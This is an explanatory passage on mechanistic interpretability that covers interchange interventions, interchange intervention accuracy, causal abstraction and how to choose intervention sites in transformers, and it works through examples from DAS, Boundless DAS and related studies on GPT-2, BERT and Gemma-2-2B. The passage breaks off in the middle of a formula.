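# Choosing where to intervene in a language model when testing a causal hypothesis

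## Interchange experiments and the problem of where to intervene

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They try to describe a network's internal computation as an explicit algorithm with named steps and quantities. One of their main experiments is the interchange intervention, often called activation patching. The experimenter first guesses that the network computes a particular quantity on the way from input to output. To test this, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it should if the guess is right.

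The hypothesis doesn't specify which part of the internal state to copy. A language model produces thousands of internal vectors in a single run, and the quantity could be encoded in any one of them, in a small part of one, or across several. The experimenter has to choose a location first, and a bad choice can make a correct hypothesis look false.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length). A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. At each position, an attention head brings in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. In a model that predicts the next word, a head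 can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The feed-forward network, which is made of units called neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

Both kinds of component add their output to the vector already at a position. The running total, which builds up from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token and predicts the token with the highest score. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and residual-stream vectors 2,304 numbers long.

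The information in a vector depends on its layer and position. In the prompt "1 + 2 + 3 =", the vector at the token "1" can't contain information about the 2 or the 3, because those tokens come later. The vector at the token "2" starts with information about the 2 alone. An attention head in some layer may bring in the 1, and a later feed-forward network may add the two digits. To find that sum, an experimenter has to intervene at the right position, in a layer late enough that the sum has been computed but early enough that the rest of the network still uses it.

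### Swapping a variable and swapping a vector

Researchers express their guess about the network's algorithm as a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a rule for each that determines its value from the values of the others. This definition also covers neural networks, with neurons as the variables, but here "causal model" means the small, explicit algorithm that a researcher proposes as a description of the network.

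*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses addition as a simple example. A network receives three digits a, b and c and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the proposed causal model has one intermediate variable, P = a + b, and outputs P + c. A rival causal model might add b and c first. Both models give the right answer on every input, and so does the network, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish between them.

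An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), for which P is 3 and the output is 6, and let the source be (4, 5, 6), for which P is 9 and the output is 15. In the causal model, the intervention keeps the base input, sets P to its source value, and recomputes whatever depends on P. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, where 3 is the third number in the base. This half of the experiment is arithmetic, since the researcher wrote the causal model and knows all its rules.

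For the other half of the experiment, the experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the values at some site, the place in the network that the intervention will alter. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, replaces the values at that site with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the site holds P and the network uses it as the causal model describes, the output must be 12. Since 12 is not the correct answer for either input, a network that outputs 12 does so because of the swapped values.

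Write C for the causal model, N for the network, x for the base input, x′ for the source input, Z for the variable under test and s for the site. The two halves are then:

```
causal model:   C( x ; Z ← Z(x′) )
network:        N( x ; s ← s(x′) )
```

The arrow means "overwrite with". One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

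```
IIA = (1/T) × Σ [ N( x_t ; s ← s(x′_t) )  agrees with  C( x_t ; Z ← Z(x′_t) ) ]
```

The sum runs over T base/source pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they differ. For a language model, agreement usually means that the highest-scoring token after the swap is the one the causal model predicts. Some pairs should change the variable's value and others should leave it the same, since a swap that should have no effect also tests the hypothesis. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

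Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the score in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and defined it over every ordered pair of possible inputs. This is feasible for three digits, which give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Researchers working with English prompts sample pairs because covering all of them is infeasible.

Their paper also contains a network, small enough to check by hand, that gets every input right but has an IIA below 100%. The task is logical AND on two inputs p and q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden units. The first computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the second computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1. The causal model has one variable that copies p and one that copies q, and the hypothesis places the first variable in the first unit and the second in the second. If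 the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping the first unit combines 0.45 from the source with 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The causal model predicts "true", because it combines a true p from the source with a true q from the base. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each variable, and the network disagrees with the causal model on 6 of the 32 swaps, so IIA is 81.25%.

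### A failed swap has two explanations

A causal model contains variables and rules but no locations, so to run the network half of the experiment, the researcher must also claim that the variable sits at a particular site. Geiger and colleagues made this explicit in their 2021 paper on causal abstractions. In their method, the researcher states a causal model, searches for an alignment between its variables and places in the network, and then runs the swaps. They treat each candidate alignment as a separate hypothesis about where the network stores and uses the values.

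The swap tests the two claims together, so agreement supports both, but disagreement shows only that at least one is false. The table gives the adder's output after a swap into the base (1, 2, 3), depending on what the chosen site carries. The first column of results uses the source from above, and the second uses the source (2, 5, 9).

| What the site carries | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (2, 5, 9) |
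|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a and b, or their sum P | 12 | 10 |
| b and c, or their sum | 12 | 15 |
| a and c, or their sum | 12 | 13 |
| All three, or the total | 15 | 16 |

If the output stays at 6, the network may compute P exactly as proposed but store it two layers further up, or it may never compute P because it adds b and c first. More runs at the same site won't distinguish these two cases. An output of 15 is a little more informative, since it suggests that the swap carried over too much, perhaps because the layer is so late that the total is already computed. But that result is also compatible with a correct causal model and a badly chosen site.

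In the first column, the source (4, 5, 6) exceeds the base by 3 in every digit, so a site with b + c gives 12 just as a site with a + b does. An experimenter who used only this pair could accept the wrong algorithm. The second source gives a different result in each of the eight rows, which is a good reason to compute IIA over varied pairs.

An intervention site can be wrong even when the layer and token are right. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built another two-unit network for logical AND. Its first unit computes roughly 0.94p − 0.34q and its second roughly 0.34p + 0.94q. It outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. With base (false, true) and source (true, true), replacing the first unit's base value with its source value gives a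 sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the causal model predicts "true". Taken at face value, this result refutes the hypothesis that the network handles p and q as separate quantities.

That verdict would be a mistake, because the network's weights only rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees. Rotating the two hidden values back by the same angle gives exactly p as the first coordinate and q as the second. If we swap the first rotated coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the network outputs "true" as predicted, and every other pair of inputs passes as well. The information was in the right layer, but it lay along a direction that mixes the two units, so swapping a single unit did not isolate it. The paper calls the earlier negative conclusion spurious because it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS),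 finds such rotations by training.

The claim "this network computes P" means that the swaps work at some site. Finding one such site is enough to support the claim. To reject it, a researcher has to argue that no site would have worked, and that argument is only as strong as the search behind it, so low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at one hand-picked site is weak evidence against a causal model.

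### How early experiments dealt with location

Copying an internal value from one run into another came into language-model research from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the input and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the input contains "man". They did the same with attention heads, and found much of the effect in a small part of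 the network.

The question here was always which components carry the effect, but it involved no causal model with a variable like P. The measurement gives the size of the effect that flows through a neuron but does not predict what the output should be after the swap.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) added the prediction and named the interchange intervention. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word (for example, "plants" in one and "flowers" in the other), with or without a "not" before that word. The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, and a rule that reverses that relation under negation. The network was BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads whole sentences in both directions. The researchers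 considered only three tokens at each layer (the two differing words and a special token that BERT uses for classification), which left 36 candidate vectors.

They could not test even 36 locations fully, so they ran a random selection of swaps at each and picked the most promising vector, which was in the third layer above the changed word of the second sentence. There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair in a dataset of 2,678 examples. The causal model did not hold across the whole dataset, but it did hold within several subsets, the largest of 98 examples, in which every swap came out as predicted. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets larger than 20 would be less than one in a hundred million. Three of their four caveats concerned the choice of site. They had run the full set of swaps at only one location, BERT might keep the relation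 in different places for different inputs, and whole vectors might be too coarse a unit. The fourth was that their search for subsets was greedy, so it could have missed larger ones.

In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a harder inference task, with a tree of variables instead of one. They wrote that in principle any location could be the right one for any variable, but that testing them all would be intractable, so they restricted each variable to vectors above the words it concerns and above two special tokens. For the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, the best site was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence, a location that seems hard to predict in advance.

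They also checked whether a simpler method would have found it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from a network's vectors. Probes could recover the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps changed the output as predicted at only a few. A vector can contain a quantity that the rest of the network never uses, and a probe can't detect whether the quantity is used. Probing therefore does little to narrow down where to intervene.

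### Counting the candidates

The number of places to intervene has grown since BERT. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 26 layers, so a 40-token prompt gives 26 × 40 = 1,040 combinations of layer and position, each with its own residual-stream vector. Testing every combination with 1,000 base/source pairs takes more than a million altered runs.

That figure assumes the experimenter always swaps the whole vector. This may be too coarse, as the rotated AND network shows, because a vector often carries several things at once and swapping all of it changes them all. If a site can be a single coordinate, the 1,040 vectors contain about 2.4 million candidates. If it can be any group of coordinates, each vector alone has 2^2304. If it can be any subspace, including rotated directions, the number of candidates is infinite. Attention heads and individual neurons add candidates that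 the count leaves out.

Researchers can narrow the search by choosing in advance which sites to test, as both BERT studies did, but they may exclude the right site. Geiger and colleagues raised this worry when they introduced DAS, noting that researchers may miss the best alignment when exhaustive search is impossible.

### What causal abstraction requires

IIA is a practical score for something that has a stricter definition. When a causal model describes a network exactly, researchers say that it is a causal abstraction of the network. The version that matters here is constructive abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues set out in their general theory. It begins with an alignment. Each variable of the causal model gets its own group of the network's internal values, the groups do not overlap, and a leftover group collects everything that the causal model ignores. Each variable also gets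 a translation, a map that turns the state of its group into a value of the variable. Call the combined translation τ. The causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation,

```
τ( N_i(x) ) = C_τ(i)( τ(x) )
```

Altering the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and then altering the causal model.

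Satisfying this equation requires more than a high IIA. The equation covers all the variables, whereas IIA measures only the output. That matters when one intermediate variable feeds another. In column addition, for instance, each carry affects the next, so swapping the first carry must also produce the right value at the site of the second, even on inputs where the final digits come out right anyway. The equation also covers interventions on several variables at once. For a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes, with three possible shapes and two intermediate variables, the full check includes 81² = 6,561 swaps from a single source and 81³ = 531,441 swaps that take the two variables from two different sources.

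Exact abstraction must hold for every pair of inputs, so a single counterexample refutes it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over the pairs the experimenter sampled, so an IIA of 0.99 means that at least one pair failed and the abstraction is not exact.

The translation from network states to values of the causal variable is a further requirement, and it may not exist. If two inputs produce the same state at a site but different values of the variable in the causal model, no map from that state to the variable can be correct for both. Chang and colleagues point out that a handle, their term for the finished recipe for altering a network, specifies what to change but includes no such map. They conclude that high IIA supports a proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

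If the causal model has a single intermediate variable and the experimenter tests every ordered pair of inputs, an IIA of 1 satisfies the definition of abstraction that Geiger and colleagues gave when they introduced the score. The three-digit adder meets these conditions, with a million pairs to test. Language models in practice do not, and for them IIA serves as a graded measure of approximate abstraction.

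Even the exact definition of abstraction doesn't help find where to intervene, because abstraction holds or fails under a particular alignment. Once the groups and the meaning of the inputs are fixed, the remaining translations can be found by running the two models side by side, but the groups have to be chosen some other way.

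## What can serve as a site

A layer and a token position pick out one activation vector. The experimenter still has to decide how much of that vector to replace, and along which directions. Most of the options in use are special cases of one formula, which Chang and colleagues write for a general site. Let h_base and h_source be the vectors at the chosen layer and position on the base and source inputs, each d numbers long. Let W be a matrix whose r columns are directions in that space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The swap is

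```
h  ←  h_base + W Wᵀ ( h_source − h_base )
```

The bracket is the difference between the two runs' vectors at this place. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the component of that difference along each of the r directions, and multiplying by W turns those r components back into a vector of length d. Adding the result to the base vector sets it to its source value along the chosen directions and leaves it unchanged in all directions orthogonal to them.

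The rotated AND network is small enough to show this by hand. Its hidden vector is p × (0.94, 0.34) + q × (−0.34, 0.94), so the direction for p is W = (0.94, 0.34). With base (false, true) and source (true, false), the hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.34), which differ by (1.28, −0.60). The component of that difference along W is 1.28 × 0.94 − 0.60 × 0.34 = 1.00, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector and gives (0.60, 1.28). The two units sum to 1.88, which is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", matching the causal model's output. Replacing the full vector would also have copied the source's false q, giving a sum of 1.28 and the output "false".

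### The kinds of site

The simplest sites differ only in the columns of W. "Neuron" here means any single coordinate of an activation vector, including one in the residual stream.

| Site | Columns of W | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | All d coordinate directions | h ← h_source |
| Single neuron | Coordinate direction i | h[i] ← h_source[i] |
| Coordinate block | The coordinate directions in a group B | h[i] ← h_source[i] for every i in B |
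| PCA span | Some of the principal components | General formula, with W fitted to activations |
| Rotated subspace | r directions found by training | General formula, with W fitted to the causal model's predictions |

Single neurons would be the most convenient unit, but Geiger and colleagues consider them insufficient because one neuron often helps represent several concepts. To address this, the sites in the last two rows of the table can be directions that combine neurons.

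Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of activation vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It ignores the causal model, so a variable may be spread over many components, and a component with a lot of variation may have no effect on the output. It also needs enough data, since a hundred vectors can vary in at most 99 directions, however long they are. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *MIB* benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, suspect that this is why PCA did poorly on a multiple-choice task with about 100 examples. A rotated subspace, the kind of site that DAS uses, takes the causal model into account because its directions are trained on the swaps themselves, but this requires much more computation.

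An attention head's output is another common site. Swapping a head's output a changes only the term that this head adds to the residual stream:

```
residual stream  ←  residual stream + ( a_source − a_base )
```

To swap part of a head's output, the experimenter uses the general formula with a in place of h. Mueller and colleagues swapped both whole head outputs and parts of them in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They studied four heads that earlier work had found to lower the score of the repeated name. Their causal model has two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. They tried every way of assigning whole heads to these variables, and the best one assigned three heads to position and the fourth to identity. Aligning each variable with directions inside the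 heads' outputs improved the fit further.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't quite fit the general formula. An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from the features. Write z for the features, S for the chosen ones, and D_S for the decoder directions that belong to them. With a linear decoder, the swap is

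```
h  ←  h_base + D_S ( z_source[S] − z_base[S] )
```

There are more features than coordinates, so the decoder directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and the encoder is not just the decoder run backwards. The rebuilt vector also never exactly matches the original. To correct for this, Mueller and colleagues add the base vector's reconstruction error back after the swap, as in the formula above. Because that error stays in place, swapping every feature of an SAE is still not a full-vector swap.

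PCA and SAEs supply candidate directions or features but don't indicate which ones correspond to the variable. A learned mask can make that selection. The method goes by the abbreviation DBM, which papers expand as either desiderata-based masking or differential binary masking. It gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the base value and 1 takes the source value. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction, while a gradually falling temperature setting pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. For coordinates or principal components, W then holds all d directions, M is a diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal, and the swap is

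```
h  ←  h_base + W M Wᵀ ( h_source − h_base )
```

The mask only chooses among existing directions and, unlike a rotated subspace, does not create new ones. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) trained masks on four SAEs to pick out features that change which country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. The SAE features did not reliably match plain neurons at this task. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies the same masking step to components derived from the local geometry of activation space, so this new way of dividing up activations can be tested in the same way as older ones.

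All of these fit a wider definition of a site as a featurizer plus a choice of coordinates. The experimenter maps both vectors into the featurizer's coordinates, replaces the chosen ones, and maps the result back. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built around MIB, describes a submission as a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the dimensions that encode the variable. The featurizer need not be linear, which could matter for variables such as the carry digit in two-digit addition, for which Mueller and colleagues found no convincing site. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that none of their linear sites could isolate.

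### How the size of a site changes the claim

A full-vector swap at the last layer and the last token position replaces everything the network uses to predict the next token, so the network must output whatever it outputs on the source input. If the variable under test is the answer itself, the causal model predicts the same output, and the swap succeeds whenever the network gets the source input right. Mueller and colleagues call this success "logically guaranteed". In their multiple-choice task, full-vector swaps for the answer letter averaged only 61% over all layers in Gemma-2-2B and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B. The swaps reached 100% at the best layer in both models, but that result is not evidence about how either model arrives at its answer.

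The same swap fails for a variable that differs from the output. The causal model for the multiple-choice task has two variables, an answer pointer (the position of the correct option, first to fourth) and an answer token (the letter printed beside it). Suppose the base's options are labeled A to D, and the source's correct option is the second, labeled K. Swapping the pointer should make the network output B, the base's label for its second option, while swapping the answer token should make it output K. The full-vector swap at the end makes it output K, so it passes the test for the answer token and fails the test for the pointer.

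A small site makes the claim more specific, because it means that r directions are enough to change the variable while the other d − r keep their base values. A small site is also harder to find, because a random r-dimensional subspace captures on average only r/d of the squared length of any given vector. A random site of half the width captures half. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random 32-dimensional site captures about 1.4% on average, so it will contain very little of the variable.

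How large a site should be depends on the variable. For trained subspaces, Mueller and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions for the answer pointer but half the residual stream for the answer token, reasoning that token identities occupy more dimensions. Size also depends on the coordinates. In one run by Chang and colleagues on the same task, three methods placed the pointer at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. A mask over plain coordinates used 1,152 of them, a mask over principal components used 219, and DAS used 32 trained directions. A variable that lies along a few directions can involve many plain coordinates if those directions aren't aligned with the coordinate axes, so the first figure isn't evidence that the pointer takes up half the vector.

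### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

A study by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, shows how a variable equal to the output can pass a causal test at a site of any depth. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model then got all 1,000 possible inputs right.

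They then tested seven causal models, each with a single intermediate variable: one of the inputs (X, Y or Z), a partial sum (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), or the total. The prompt "X+Y+Z=" has six tokens, and the researchers let a site span all six positions, which gives 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers per layer. For each layer and causal model, they used DAS to look for a subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions within those numbers. They also tried sizes from 4 to 32 for two of the models. Results were stable across the three main sizes, and the ones below are for 256 dimensions, about 6% of the numbers at a layer.

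| Variable | Up to layer 4 | Between layers 4 and 11 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone | Localised | Partly accurate, Z best | Not localised |
| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z | Not reported as localised | Partly accurate, X + Y best | Not localised |
| X + Y + Z | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

The top row fits a network that keeps the three numbers separate at first and combines them later. Once only the total is left, no swap can change X alone. For example, take the base (1, 2, 3) and the sources (4, 5, 6) and (2, 5, 8). Swapping in X should give 9 with the first source and 7 with the second. But both sources add up to 15, so a site that contains only the total has the same value for both, and the two swaps must give the same output. X + Y probably does better than the other partial sums because of the order of the tokens. At the token Y, an attention head can draw on X but not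 yet on Z.

Given the top row, it is very unlikely that the network has the total from the first layer on, though the bottom row might suggest it. A subspace of 256 dimensions has room for all three numbers separately, and copying all three from the source produces the source's total just as copying the total would. Pîslar and colleagues call the causal model in the bottom row trivial because it treats everything between input and output as a black box. Its perfect score shows that 256 of the 4,608 dimensions are enough to transmit everything about the input that affects the answer, but it doesn't show where the addition happens.

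So early-layer swaps can also succeed trivially, as late full-vector swaps do. Any variable equal to the output will pass at an early layer if the site is large enough to contain what the output is computed from.

### Computed, carried and read

"Where is this variable?" can mean where the network computes it, carries it, or reads it. The network computes a variable at the component that first writes it into the residual stream, carries it through the layers and positions where its value remains available for later use, and reads it at the component that uses it to work out something else.

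A swap in the residual stream tests whether a site carries the variable. If a feed-forward network in layer 8 writes a variable and an attention head in layer 15 is the only component that reads it, swaps after any layer from 8 to 14 can succeed. Small differences in how cleanly the variable separates from everything else may determine which of these layers scores best. The start and end of the range are therefore better evidence than the best-scoring layer of where the network computes and reads the variable, respectively. After the last component that reads the variable, its value may still be in the vector, but swapping it has no effect. For example, swapping a vector after the last layer at any position but the final one does not change the next token.

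Other sites give more direct evidence. Swapping the output of one attention head or feed-forward network tests whether that component supplies the variable. To test which components use the variable, researchers apply path patching, which Geiger and colleagues describe as an intervention on the connections between components. The experimenter swaps one component's value but lets the change reach only chosen components, and can hold others at their base values.

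In the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues used DAS on Gemma-2-2B to isolate the answer pointer at the letter of the correct option in the middle layers and at the final token in later layers. This suggests that the network determines which option is correct at one position and then moves the result to the position where it makes its prediction. The first site has no fixed position number because the correct letter moves from prompt to prompt, so the experimenter has to know the right answer to find it.

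Chang and colleagues searched only the final token, so they could not have found the earlier site. In the one run for which they list layers, six of nine methods placed the pointer at layer 17, and all nine placed the answer token in layers 20 to 24. That order matches the causal model, which first finds the correct option and then looks up its letter. Yet Mueller and colleagues could isolate the answer token at nearly every layer with DAS. This is probably because they also searched at the correct letter's token position, where the letter is present from the first layer as part of the prompt, long before the network selects it as the answer. Replacing the letter there effectively relabels the option, so the network outputs the new label.

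### Variables with several sites

A variable can have several good sites, because the residual stream carries it through consecutive layers and attention heads copy it to other positions. If two sites both pass the intervention test, both carry the variable, even if one scores higher.

A single site may also not be enough. Several components may each contribute part of a variable, as the three heads for name position do in GPT-2 small. Or the network may keep two copies of the variable and read both. Swapping one copy then leaves the other at its base value, and the output may follow either or neither. In both cases, the experimenter has to alter the sites together. Chang and colleagues allow a handle to include several sites, and they apply the changes in the order the network runs, so each change acts on a state already altered by the earlier ones. When they searched all layers of Gemma-2-2B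 at once using principal components, one handle for the answer pointer combined 705 directions from five layers between 14 and 23. The variable may really be spread across those layers, but the handle may also be redundant, since other methods found a usable site at layer 17 alone.

Finally, the right site may depend on the input. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of their adder gave partial accuracies because, at a given layer, the network may already have added two of the numbers for some inputs but not for others. They therefore assign different inputs to different causal models, and assign the inputs that fit none of them to the trivial model. They tried this on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs at layer 10, but one combination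 of two covered 75%. Some of this gain comes from the method itself, because a second causal model gives each input another chance to fit, and the researchers scored the assignment on the same swaps they used to choose it.

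## Training an aligned subspace at every candidate site

There are infinitely many rotated subspaces, so an experimenter can't test them all. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, learns the directions by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts with random values for the directions, computes how a small change to each value would affect the loss (a measure of error), and adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss. DAS changes only the directions and keeps the network and the causal model fixed.

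### How DAS works

To look for a variable Z, the experimenter goes through these steps:

1. Fix a layer, a token position and a subspace size k.
2. Take a random orthogonal matrix Q, which is like W in the general swap formula but has all d columns. Multiplying an activation vector by Qᵀ rotates it into new coordinates, one for each column.
3. Run the network on a base and a source and rotate both vectors. Overwrite the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate the result back, and let the remaining layers finish.
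4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust Q to make the predicted output more probable. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs.
5. Measure IIA with the finished Q.
6. Start again with another layer, position or k, and keep the combination with the highest IIA.

Step 3 is the general swap formula with the first k columns of Q as W. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the causal model's prediction:

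```
y_t   =  C( x_t ; Z ← Z(x′_t) )
loss  =  − Σ log P( y_t  |  x_t ;  h ← h_base + W Wᵀ ( h_source − h_base ) )
```

The sum runs over the training pairs, and P is the probability the network gives to y_t after the swap. Only the first k columns of Q appear in the loss, so later implementations, including the one Mueller and colleagues used, learn only those columns. For a vector of 512 numbers and k = 2, they learn 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

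IIA can't guide training because it counts correct outputs, and a very small rotation usually leaves that count unchanged, whereas the probabilities in the loss change smoothly. In the rotated AND network, the hidden vector has two coordinates, so with k = 1, training only has to learn the angle of W. The table gives the sum of the two hidden units after a swap meant to change p. The network outputs "true" when this sum exceeds 1.8.

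| Angle of W | Base (false, true), source (true, true): should output "true" | Base (true, false), source (true, true): should output "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| 10° | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| 20° | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| 45° | 1.88 | 1.88 |

On the first pair, the output is wrong until about 14 degrees, but the sum rises from the start, so the gradient gives the direction to turn. This pair alone would not rule out 45 degrees, but the second pair does. Its p is the same in base and source, so the swap should have no effect, yet at 45 degrees W picks up enough of q to change the output. DAS therefore needs training pairs that leave the variable unchanged as well as pairs that change it.

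### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a task from developmental psychology. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z both hold or both fail. They trained a small network with three hidden layers to do this perfectly, then tested three causal models that also solve the task. The first has a variable for each equality, the second has one only for w = x, and the third has one only for the identity of w. For comparison, they ran a brute-force search over groups of adjacent neurons, with no rotation. The table gives the best IIA across the sizes they tried. Chance is about 0.50.

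| Causal model | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Both equalities | Brute force | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| w = x only | DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| w = x only | Brute force | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Identity of w | DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Identity of w | Brute force | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

An experimenter who had searched only neurons would have rejected a causal model that fits perfectly. Running DAS only on layer 2 or 3 would have led to the same mistake, which is why step 6 matters.

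The second experiment used the word-entailment task from the 2020 BERT study, in which two sentences differ in one word and may contain a "not". Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then looked for variables representing whether a negation is present and whether the first word entails the second. In layer 9, they used DAS to find 256 dimensions for each variable, with an IIA of 1.00. The best IIA for the pair was 0.67 in layer 7 and 0.92 in layer 11.

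They then froze the rotation and trained a second one inside the entailment subspace to find the identity of a single word, which reached an IIA of 0.98. So the subspace that seemed to represent the relation between the two words was carrying the words themselves, much as a site in the three-digit adder can appear to represent a + b when it carries a and b separately. The same check on the equality network gave about 0.51, so that network seems to store the relation w = x without storing the objects themselves.

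These scores have some weaknesses. They come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three random starts. The paper lists the same nine brute-force scores for both tasks. This looks like a copying error, so the brute-force comparison is safe to use only for the first task.

DAS can also find a seemingly aligned subspace in a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the equality task. IIA also stayed at chance in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide random layer has so many directions that some happen to change the output as the hypothesis predicts.

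### The cost of a sweep

One DAS training run covers one combination of layer, position and k, and a complete search has to repeat it for all of them:

```
runs  =  layers × positions × sizes × variables × random starts
```

For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a 40-token prompt, five values of k, two variables and three random starts require 26 × 40 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 31,200 training runs. At ten minutes each, they would take about seven months on one GPU. Each training run also takes much more compute than testing a full-vector swap, which might need 1,000 altered forward passes. Training on 20,000 pairs three times needs 60,000, each followed by a backward pass to compute the gradients.

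DAS was still much faster than an exhaustive search over neurons would be. Geiger and colleagues measured 502 seconds for DAS on one layer of the equality network. A brute-force search took 31 seconds, but it covered only 32 groups of neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and trying them all at that speed would take about 19 years.

Researchers shrink the sweep by fixing some choices in advance. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues looked only at the classification token, because rotating all the tokens of a layer together would have needed a matrix of about 15.4 billion numbers. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a brute-force search over subspace sizes, with separate training for each size. Chang and colleagues swept 3 layers and 16 sizes per variable on a version of the equality network with only 48 hidden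 neurons. On Gemma-2-2B, their sweep took about eight and a half hours even though it covered only the final token. The sweep can be worth the time, since DAS had the highest average IIA of the nine methods they compared there.

### Boundless DAS: learning the size

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed k from the sweep. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of consecutive rotated coordinates, and training moves the boundaries between the blocks. A boundary that jumped from one whole number to the next would have no gradient, so the method replaces it with a soft mask. For variable j, the weight on rotated coordinate i is

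```
M_j[i]  =  sigmoid( (i − b_j) / β ) × sigmoid( (b_{j+1} − i) / β )
```

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is close to 1 to the right of the block's left boundary b_j, and the second is close to 1 to the left of its right boundary b_{j+1}. The temperature β controls how gradual the transition is. With boundaries at 0 and 300 and β = 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 a weight of 0.27. With β = 0.1 the weights are 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training and rounded the weights to 0 or 1 for the final test. For a single variable, with z for the rotated vector, the swap during training is

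```
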